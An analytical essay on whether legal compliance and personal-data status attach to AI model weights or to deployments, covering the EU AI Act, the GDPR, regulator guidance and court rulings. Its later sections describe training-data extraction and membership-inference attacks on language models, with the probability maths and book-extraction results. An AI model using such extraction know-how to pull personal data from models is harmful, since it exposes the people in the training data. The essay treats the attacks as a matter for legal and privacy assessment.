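# Can legal compliance be a property of model weights rather than of deployments?

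## What it could mean for a model to be compliant

Legal compliance ordinarily describes what people and organisations do. A company complies with data protection law when it handles personal information as the law requires, and with product law when it sells only goods that meet the legal standard. AI developers and vendors also call models compliant. In 2025, a group of Swiss universities and research centres released Apertus, a family of language models that anyone may download. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) called the models "open and compliant" in the title of their technical report, *Apertus*.

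A downloadable model is a file that people can copy, alter and use in ways its makers never hear about. A buyer would like to rely on the maker's assurance that the model complies without repeating the maker's work, and a regulator has to decide whether to examine the file, the maker's records or the buyer's conduct. Whether the buyer can rely on that assurance and what the regulator should examine depend on the legal requirement and, before that, on what exactly counts as "the model".

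### The path of one request

Suppose a city runs a chatbot for tenants, and a tenant types a question about notice periods into its interface, a web page. An input filter checks the text for material the city does not want to process. The software then puts a system prompt, which the tenant does not see, before the question. This prompt contains standing instructions to discuss only housing. The software may also search a database of the city's housing rules and add the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

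The text then reaches the model. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, about 70 billion in the larger Apertus model. Its architecture specifies which numbers to multiply, in what order, and through how many layers (80 in that model). The computation yields a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. An output filter checks the answer, and the web page displays it.

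The weights and the architecture make up the AI model. The AI system is the model plus the other parts on that path, such as the interface, the instructions, the filters and the database. The deployment is the city's use of the system to advise its tenants. If a games company used the same weights with its own prompt and interface, that would be a second system containing the same model.

### Two European laws

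The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers almost anything done with personal data, from collecting it to erasing it. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent, must inform the people concerned, and must respond when they ask to see, correct or erase their data. Developers who train a language model on web text collect personal data, and a chatbot's operator handles any personal data its users type. Whether the GDPR also covers the trained weights depends on how likely it is that someone could obtain information about identifiable people from them.

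The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or EU AI Act, is a law about products. It distinguishes providers, who place a system or model on the market, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Its requirements increase with risk, and the European Commission describes four levels: forbidden practices; high-risk systems, which must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight; systems such as chatbots, whose providers have some transparency duties to the public; and everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. Legislators first built the Act around systems in their context of use. The think tank CERRE (2025) recounts that after ChatGPT arrived during the negotiations, they added a parallel regime for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The duties in that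 regime have applied since August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

### Where the model ends

The AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties but does not define "AI model". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's 68 original definitions, has entries for "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but none for "AI model" alone. It describes a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" with certain further features. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, adds only that models are components of systems and need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems.

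In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked elsewhere for a firmer definition and found little agreement. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. In these they found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models. Most of the official definitions come from documents of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which had borrowed from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a program's internal picture of the world. The program uses this model to predict the results of an action, and another part of the program chooses the action.

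The OECD still used "model" in that sense in 2019. In 2022 it merged the picture of the world with the part that turns inputs into outputs, and by 2024 a single OECD memorandum described a model as a component, a representation and an input-output function. The last description fits a language model, which produces the answer itself. This inconsistency did little harm in the OECD's work, which expressly left liability aside. It matters more in a European law that uses related vocabulary to assign responsibility.

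For neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly as its trained parameters (the weights) and their architecture. They ask whether each part is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Architecture doesn't meet the second criterion, but they include it because weights cannot compute anything without it.

| Part | Inside the model, according to Sun and colleagues? | Reason |
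|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Trained parameters |
| Architecture | Yes | The weights cannot compute without it |
| Adapter | Yes | Trained parameters that work only with the base model |
| User's question | No | Passing data, not a component |
| System prompt | No | Text, not trained parameters |
| Retrieval database | No | Stored data, not trained parameters |
| Temperature | No | A setting that the operator can change |
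| Filter | Sometimes | Some filters are rules, others have trained parameters |

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights frozen. On this definition, attaching an adapter changes the model even though the original file is unchanged. A running model's weights may therefore be in two files, and evidence about the original file covers only some of the weights in use.

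System prompts present the reverse difficulty, since an operator can use one to transform a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies an incentive for deployers to use prompts instead of further training. A deployer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial, roughly, if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the assessment's result. To avoid those duties, a deployer might steer the model with prompts and argue that nothing substantial had changed, even if the effect was the same as that of further training.

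Sun and colleagues are less settled on whether filters belong to the model. A list of banned words is plainly outside it. A filter that is a trained classifier has parameters, and they allow that it may sometimes count as part of the model, but in discussing the AI Act they treat filters as parts of the system. Their own rule for composite models suggests a clearer answer. It treats trained parts as one model when they produce a single inference together and are of no use separately. A classifier that screens another model's answers is useful separately, so it is better seen as a second model in the same system.

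Vendors do not consistently distinguish models from systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. A vendor's "compliant model" may likewise include more than the weights, and someone who takes only the weights may lose the parts that the assurance of compliance depended on.

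Regulators have also sometimes targeted different parts of a system. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, converted billions of scraped photographs into a searchable database of faceprints. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but let the company sell the recognition algorithm without it. European regulators objected to every step, from collecting the photographs to creating the faceprints. With their proposed definition, Sun and colleagues give the parties a common name for the thing in dispute. It would not have decided which approach was right, and they do not suggest that it would.

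### Duties on people, status for things

Model weights are a file, and a file cannot owe a legal duty or be fined. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that explicit output was inherent in the language model they had integrated from another company. Sun and colleagues report that the court instead considered the developers' own actions, including their changes to system prompts and safety settings. The developers have appealed.

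The law also gives things a status. When an authority approves a type of car, the approval covers every car the manufacturer builds to that design. Similarly, a provider uses the CE marking under the AI Act to indicate that a system conforms to the requirements. Under the 2026 amendment, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules start may add further units of the same "type and model" without new obligations, as long as the design is unchanged.

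The law can also prohibit a thing itself. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market a system for generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems with other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The provider's liability therefore depends on the characteristics of the system. For deployers, liability depends on what they intend to use the system for, so someone who uses the same unprotected system to make lawful pictures does not break the ban.

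### Four claims

"This model is compliant" can stand for four claims, which call for different evidence.

A content claim is about what the weights contain. For example, a developer might claim that nobody can extract personal data from the weights, so the GDPR does not restrict storing or sharing them. To check this, an examiner needs the weights, and usually the training data as well, to recognise a leaked passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues make a related claim about Apertus. They trained it with a method that skips some words of each passage when scoring the model's predictions, which makes whole passages harder to learn. They found that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of text that appeared 128 times in training. Their claim is narrower because a model that cannot reproduce a web page may still output a fact about the person the page describes.

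An origin claim is about how the weights were produced. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content, according to Commission guidelines reproduced by the news site PPC Land (2025). The evidence for an origin claim is mostly outside the weights file, in crawl logs, licences and the training data. The Apertus team excluded websites whose owners had opted out through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated crawlers. It also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to pages from earlier crawls. Because the team released its data scripts and training code, outsiders can check much of this.

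A legal problem with how a model was trained can remain after the provider changes the service. The Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it saw no adequate legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights. Sun and colleagues note that the company did not publicly say whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training.

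A behaviour claim is about what the model does when someone runs it, for example that it will not produce the intimate images the 2026 amendment bans. An examiner has to test the claim with many requests, including attempts to get round the safeguards, because the amendment takes foreseeable misuse into account. The examiner must also decide whether to run the weights alone or inside a product, since the same weights could fail the test alone and pass it in a product with good safeguards. Of the safeguards the legislators list, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse affect the weights, while output filters and abuse detection are separate parts of the system.

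The fourth, a use claim, is that a system meets the legal requirements for a stated use, such as ranking job applicants. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems show this through a conformity assessment, which starts from the intended purpose, the use the provider specifies. An examiner would read the technical documentation, test the system on the kind of applicants it will rank, and check whether recruiters can understand and overrule it. Some of the evidence exists only at the employer's premises. Hernández-Cano and colleagues make no use claim for Apertus and warn that it "should only be deployed after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

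### One file in three places

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Three organisations download the same weights and leave them unchanged. A software company builds the model into a tool that drafts emails, a recruitment agency uses it to rank CVs, and a hospital uses it to advise emergency staff on which patients to see first.

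Under the AI Act, the email tool attracts transparency duties at most. Ranking CVs is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it can also trigger the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Emergency patient triage is on the high-risk list too, and the hospital's adviser may also be a medical device. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a device is high-risk regardless of the list if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the rules that apply to an AI agent depend on its field of use, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design.

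The file's contents and the way its developer made it are the same in all three places. The model's behaviour may differ, because each organisation adds its own prompts and filters. The consequences of an error also differ, from a clumsy sentence in an email to a lost interview or a patient who waits too long. The hospital still needs to know how the developer made the file, because it may have to assess the risks to patients' data before it starts using the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that such an assessment depends on information that the system's provider must first get from the model's developer, who may not know that the hospital exists.

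## When model weights count as personal data

The software company, the recruitment agency and the hospital each keep a copy of the same weights file on a server. If that file is personal data, storing it counts as processing under the GDPR, so each of the three needs a legal basis even before anyone uses the model. The developer also needs one to put the file online. People whose data the developer used in training could ask any of the four what the file holds about them and, in some circumstances, demand that this data be erased. If the file is anonymous, the GDPR applies only to personal data in the prompts, the answers and any connected database.

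### The legal test

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person can be identified. Recital 26 says that whether someone can be identified depends on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Information that fails either condition is anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national data protection authorities, explains both conditions in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, released as a draft for public consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if someone uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates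 to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A name can do this, but so can a combination of traits, such as being the only person on a street wearing a black suit and walking a dog.

The EU's Court of Justice disregards means of identification that the law prohibits, or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour, if this makes the risk of identification insignificant in practice.

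Both conditions are disputed for model weights. It is unclear whether billions of numbers relate to any person, or whether prompting or attacking a model is a means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

### Hamburg's argument from fragments

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published the best-known argument that weights are not personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, starts with how a language model handles text. Software first splits a sentence into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word and come from a fixed vocabulary of several tens of thousands. In the paper's example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), a typical tokenizer cuts the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and gives each piece a number. The model turns each number into an embedding, a list of numbers that positions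 the token in relation to the others. Training adjusts these relations, so that after "Mü" the model will in some contexts rate "ller" as more probable than "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort").

The name "Mia Müller" is therefore not stored in the file, and the model assembles it anew each time it appears in an answer. HmbBfDI contrasts the fragments with what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which refers to a particular person or their property. The token "ller" doesn't refer to anyone, and its tendency to follow "Mü" is a fact about German. On this view, the weights fail the first condition because they do not relate to a person, so it doesn't matter what means of identification anyone has. Denmark's authority reached the same conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

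Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce training text containing personal details. HmbBfDI replies that such attacks take expertise and time, that the attacker needs the training data to tell a recovered passage from an invented one, and that German criminal law may forbid bypassing a developer's safeguards. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but HmbBfDI objects that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the staff or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

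If the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) is right that large language models store no personal data, a company that copies a model to its own server takes on no data protection duties by storing it. If the company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access, correction and sometimes erasure for the prompts and answers, but not a change to the weights. The authority also concludes that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

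HmbBfDI still advises organisations that run a model locally to add filters against the extraction of personal data. This advice is consistent with the rest of the paper only if the personal data first come into existence when the model answers, which critics dispute.

### The replies to Hamburg

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) offers four replies to the claim that model weights are not personal data. The GDPR applies regardless of format, so a photograph saved as a JPEG file is personal data although nobody can see a face in its bytes. A language model, unlike a statistical report, responds to a person's name. Information need not be accurate to be personal data, so weights are not exempt merely because the model's answers are probabilistic and often wrong. Finally, it is possible to find a personal fact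 in the weights and alter it.

They demonstrated the last point on GPT-J 6B, an open language model. It originally completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump". After they altered some of its weights with an editing tool called MEMIT, it completed the sentence with "Macron". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump". The fact must depend on the weights, since changing them changed the answer. It also seems to depend on them in more than one way, which makes erasure difficult. The researchers chose a president to avoid exposing a lesser-known person, so the experiment cannot show how much a model retains about ordinary people.

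Within days of the Hamburg paper, the Swiss law firm VISCHER published a reply by David Rosenthal, *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). It criticises the authority for looking at a model's parts and overlooking the whole, because a model holds information in the combined effect of many layers and no single token or embedding would reveal it. Rosenthal queried GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, directly rather than through the ChatGPT app. Asked for Donald Trump's birthday, it reliably gave 14 June 1946. Asked for the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, it gave 9, 14 or 3 October 1987, depending on the temperature setting. When he used the full first name, Maximilian, it gave 11 October with relatively high probability.

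VISCHER infers that the weights contain Trump's birthday but only a month and a year for "Max Schrems", and that the model guesses the day. An answer can therefore contain personal data that the weights do not. The inference rests on a few prompts to one model, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Even so, VISCHER offers a rough way to separate what a model has retained from what it makes up, which the Hamburg paper does not.

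The critics have the better argument on this point. Hamburg's reasoning would also imply that a scanned CV contains no personal data, since no single pixel relates to anyone. That doesn't mean every model contains personal data about everyone in its training text. VISCHER points out that GPT-3 took up about 350 gigabytes after training on some 45 terabytes, so it cannot have kept most of the details.

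VISCHER also disagrees with those who would apply the GDPR to every language model. It compares the weights to a vault and the prompt to the key. If a model's users have no reason to enter a prompt that would draw out personal data, the model contains none as far as they are concerned. The same weights could contain personal data in one use but not in three others. VISCHER therefore considers it a mistake to ask whether "the model" is subject to data protection law, which imposes duties on people and organisations. Moerel and Storm (2024) also reject the question in *Do LLMs 'store' personal data? This is asking the wrong question*.

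### The EDPB's answer for AI models

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out how national authorities should assess a developer's claim that a model is anonymous.

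According to the EDPB, a model can never be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about people in its training data. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic that voice, and a model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training.

Most language models have no such purpose, but the EDPB considers that personal data may still be "absorbed" in their parameters as mathematical objects. These may retain the information in the original text even if they look nothing like it. The EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even if its form hides the connection, or if it is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. This contradicts Hamburg on the first condition and makes the outcome depend on the second. Models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous",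 and authorities have to examine them case by case.

A model passes if two likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject", given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. One is the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The other is the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

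Read literally, those last words make the test very strict, because a model that gives a head of government's date of birth from memory is not anonymous, however little it retains about private citizens. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, recognize this difficulty for models that return information about public figures. They also ask how an attack on a model can count as a lawful means of identification when the Court has excluded prohibited means. They counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the Opinion and expect national authorities to diverge as a result.

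A developer can make a leak less likely without changing the weights, for example by adding an output filter that may stop a chatbot from naming someone. But anyone who has the model file can run it without the filter. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. It accepts that the result may differ between a model that only employees can use and one open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods.

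Developers have to supply the evidence, which the EDPB says can include how they chose and cleaned the data, which training methods they used, who tested the model and what the tests found. No item is conclusive, and passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that effective measures are in place, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the authority has not extracted anyone's data itself.

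### Anonymous to whom?

The Court of Justice took up a related problem in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that the SRB could match to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, held that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

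National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the Court declined to treat such coded data as personal "in all cases and for every person". Whether the data are personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has realistic means of identifying anyone, so the same data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the data were personal for the SRB at that time.

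*EDPS v SRB* weakens an argument that Nolte and colleagues make in passing. They liken the personal data in weights to coded data, which they treat as personal in every case. After the ruling, the comparison proves their point only for those who can decode the data. VISCHER had already taken this approach, based on earlier judgments, and the Court supports it on this point.

The EDPB's 2026 draft generalises the approach. An organisation must identify the parties for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous and assess the means available to each of them. A firm that processes data on a controller's instructions is assessed from the controller's perspective, so the controller cannot escape the GDPR by outsourcing. A party needs no assessment if it has no access to the data, is unlikely to receive them and has no meaningful connection to anyone who has access.

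Several of the draft's rules bear on anyone who distributes weights:

- If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data on, and it cannot rule out that the recipient is able to identify people, the data are personal for the transfer and for the recipient's later processing. They also become personal, indirectly, for the sender.
- A ban in a contract is not a ban in law. A licence that forbids extraction attempts can support technical measures but cannot replace them.
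- Organisations may generally assume that others will obey the law, but not where evidence shows a concrete risk that they won't, for example because nobody enforces the ban. This goes some way towards answering Jameson and colleagues on whether an unlawful attack can count.
- Anonymous data can become personal again. If better techniques or newly available information raise the likelihood of identification above the insignificant, the controller is accountable for any processing of the data from then on.

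The EDPB also cautions against treating a lack of motivation as a reason to call data anonymous, because motives are hard to prove, may change, and do not prevent accidents. VISCHER's argument depends on motivation. It implies that a hospital holds no personal data if its staff have no reason to ask the triage adviser about a celebrity, even though any of them could do so in seconds. The EDPB would count the information's value to the person seeking it only as offsetting the effort of getting it, which is close to nothing here.

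### Three criteria, one of which fits weights

The draft sets three criteria for the technical side of the assessment. Data are anonymous if they meet all three. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but they need further analysis.

| Criterion | Data fail if | Bearing on weights |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | They contain a unique combination of values relating to one person | Small: weights usually contain no separate records |
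| No Linkage | Someone can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere | Small, for the same reason |
| No Inference | Someone can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from them | Large: a prompt can produce such a conclusion |

The draft has no section on AI models. The EDPB discusses them under No Inference, where it cites the 2024 Opinion and notes that a user can prompt a model with what they already know about someone to learn something new. Elsewhere, it treats AI as a tool for attackers and expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper. Developers therefore have to adapt a framework that the EDPB explains mostly with tables of data about patients, employees and customers.

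An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and must depend on the data being examined rather than on general knowledge. Someone might infer from the statement "green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement Connor's personal data.

The EDPB describes a way to check for this dependence. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything about John Smith, and A the process that produces the supposedly anonymous result. If A(D) and A(D′) support the same conclusion about Smith, the conclusion comes from what is true of people like him in general, but if only A(D) supports it, the result relates to Smith. For a language model, A is the training run and A(D) is the weights. A model passes if it guesses a nurse's approximate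 salary from the job title, but fails if it gives the nurse's home address and would not have done so without the page where it appeared. Retraining a large model for each person is infeasible, so an examiner needs an approximation.

The draft gives Hamburg's side some support where an attacker cannot tell true output from false. In one of its examples, an attacker infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but can be confident only that one is right, without knowing which. The EDPB does not count this as a failure, because the attacker has learned nothing usable about anyone. Someone who collects thousands of plausible addresses from a model, most of them invented, may be in the same position. This is in tension with the 2024 Opinion, under which inaccurate, statistically inferred information can still be personal data. One way to reconcile the two is to look for stable answers,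 as VISCHER did, since an attacker can use those to separate retained data from invented data.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into Article 4(1), as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. The last sentence of the proposal added that information would not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. This is close to the opposite of the EDPB's rule on onward transfer. A platform that hosts weights without running them could have argued that the weights were not personal data for it, even if its users could identify someone from them.

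The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the change would narrow the GDPR beyond anything the Court had decided. According to National Law Review, the regulators read the judgment too broadly, though the last sentence creates uncertainty. Most member states sided with the regulators, according to a note that the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, prepared for a meeting in April. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi had already welcomed the deletion of the new definition from an early draft.

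On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It is not yet law. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the institutions then have to negotiate a common text.

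Keeping the definition of personal data leaves *EDPS v SRB* in place. France, in comments published by Table.Media (2026), welcomed the decision to keep the definition as the Court has most recently interpreted it. But keeping the definition also leaves more to interpretation. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June that the Council was giving power to the regulators whose expansive readings had made reform necessary. For model weights, those readings are now in the 2024 Opinion and the 2026 draft.

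Another part of the Council's position could make the dispute matter less to developers. KIberblick reports that a new article would expressly allow organisations to process personal data to develop and operate an AI model on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Organisations would then have a recognised legal basis for holding weights that count as personal data, although they would still have to weigh people's interests against their own and respond to requests.

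### One file, three holders

Suppose a developer has cleaned its training data so thoroughly that the weights retain information about only one identifiable person, a plumber whose bankruptcy several local news sites reported. Given the plumber's name and town, the model reliably states the year of the bankruptcy. The developer's online service has an output filter that blocks this answer.

For the developer, the file is personal data, because the developer holds the weights, can run them without the filter, and can check the answer against the news reports. Limiting access to a few employees reduces the number of possible attackers, but those employees can still get the answer.

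A customer who uses the model through an API sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives answers, but never receives the weights. If the filter is reliable, the customer is not reasonably likely to learn about the bankruptcy, so there is a good case that the model contains no personal data from the customer's perspective. The case is weaker if a reworded question gets past the filter. Either way, the developer's position is the same, because data that are anonymous only for a recipient remain personal for the party that can identify people.

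Then the developer publishes the file for download. Anyone can now run it without the filter, including investigative journalists. The Court has already taken journalists' research skills into account when assessing whether an EU press release identified someone. A licence that forbids questions about private individuals changes little. The file is personal data for a downloader who can obtain the answer with a simple prompt. VISCHER and the EDPB disagree about whether it is also personal data for a recruitment agency that downloads it and never thinks of asking about the plumber.

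The weights are identical in all three cases. For the customer, the outcome depends on a filter outside the weights and on the developer's decision not to share them.

If the bankruptcy had instead appeared on a single web page, and no attack known in 2026 could recover it, the file might be anonymous for everyone, including people who download it. If an attack published in 2028 could recover it, the file would become personal data even though the file itself had not changed. The developer could tighten the filter on its own service but could not recall the downloaded copies. The recruitment agency might then become the controller of personal data about a plumber it had never heard of.

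### Can the file alone be anonymous?

In some cases, whether model weights count as personal data does not depend on who holds them. The EDPB's example of a voice-mimicking model is not anonymous for any holder, because the model is designed to imitate an identifiable person. Nolte and colleagues note that a model developed without personal data falls outside the GDPR, at least until someone enters personal data in a prompt. But proving that a model was developed this way requires evidence from the training data, not the weights.

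Most language models lie between these extremes. For them, the EDPB's draft offers a "simplified approach" that comes close to a test of the file alone. The examiner ignores differences between holders and asks whether anyone could identify a person, assuming the best available techniques and access to any additional information. If nobody could, the data are anonymous for everyone. A developer who wants to publish weights and call them anonymous has good reason to aim for this standard, since it cannot know who will download them.

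The EDPB states that third parties cannot use the simplified approach to prove that data are personal, because a method of identification that exists somewhere may be out of reach for the party in question. A test of the weights can therefore show that a file contains no personal data for any of its holders, but a failed test does not establish that a particular holder is processing personal data. Even a pass depends on the attacks and outside information available at the time, so an examiner can check a claim such as "these weights contain no personal data" only if the developer gives a date, lists the attacks it tried, and states what it assumed the attackers knew.

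## Measuring what the weights retain

Examiners have to run a model and use its answers, or the probabilities behind them, to infer what its weights retain from training, because they cannot search the weights file for a name. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. The range is wide partly because models differ and partly because researchers measure different things.

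### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised specific training data if its weights retain that data and someone can later reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output such data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) treat extraction as proof of memorisation. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage of its training text that was not in the prompt, the passage must come from the weights. Failure to extract a passage does not rule out memorisation, because weights can retain text that nobody has found a way to extract.

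Membership inference tests the narrower question of whether a particular record was in the training data. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Disclosure* that the tester must already have the record. The tester compares the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on records from outside the training data. The test produces a statistic rather than a recovered document, but it can still reveal something sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' files, anyone who learns that a woman's file was among them learns that she was a patient. A positive result shows that the record left a trace in the weights, but not that anyone could read its contents from them. It is therefore better evidence of what the model was trained on than of what the weights contain.

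Early extraction research set out to show that models could leak training data. KC and colleagues recount that in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others generated text in bulk from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out the passages that looked memorised. They recovered hundreds of them, some with names and contact details. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Milad Nasr and others extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023 with simple, repetitive prompts. Neither project measured how likely a given person's data were to be extracted, and the EDPB's test for anonymity depends on that likelihood.

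### The chance of getting a passage out

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The software usually picks the most probable token at every step, so each passage either passes or fails. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this overlooks some memorised text. In one example, the model's first choice matched the training text for 36 tokens. The correct next token then ranked second, so the software chose a different one and the rest of the passage diverged. With ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

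Hayes and colleagues therefore work with the probability p that a single attempt produces the exact continuation. They calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate p in one pass, without generating any text.

If the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of obtaining the passage at least once is therefore

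1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001, this gives about 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. It takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

Suppose a chatbot's operator allows each user 100 attempts. A user who uses all of them on this passage has a 9.5% chance of getting it. If the operator raises the limit to 1,000, the chance rises to 63%, although the weights and p haven't changed. Hayes and colleagues suggest such limits as a safeguard, but ten users with 100 attempts each have the same 63% chance between them, and someone who has downloaded the weights faces no limit. The value of p also depends on the prompt and on settings such as the temperature. A developer who puts the risk of extraction "below 10%" is therefore describing a service, unless they also report p and the prompt and settings used to measure it.

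Hamburg's authority pointed to the difficulty of telling the right answer from the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often easy for phone or credit card numbers, which an attacker can check elsewhere. It is harder for a sentence from a private diary.

### Books as test material

Books are useful for testing this because researchers can compare a model's output with a long, known text. Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training, and tested 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated p at every position. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, the value in the example above.

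Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. About 96% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in passages that met the threshold, and 43% lay in passages the model would complete correctly at least half the time. Given only the novel's first few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. By contrast, less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was extractable from any of the models.

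Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages that researchers drew at random from all of Books3. An average like this is of little use in assessing anonymity, because the EDPB's threshold applies to each person in the training data, and a few people's data could be extracted with near certainty even when the average is low.

To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on text that the models could not have memorised. They tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear all over the web, no passage reached the threshold. In one 2025 novel, the most likely passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

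Comparisons of this kind matter even more for short facts, which are easier to guess by chance. A model is extremely unlikely to guess 50 tokens of a novel, but it will guess a person's birthday correctly about once in 365 tries. To test whether the weights contain birthdays, an examiner should therefore ask for the birthdays of people who appear in the training data and of people who don't, and check whether the model is more accurate for the first group.

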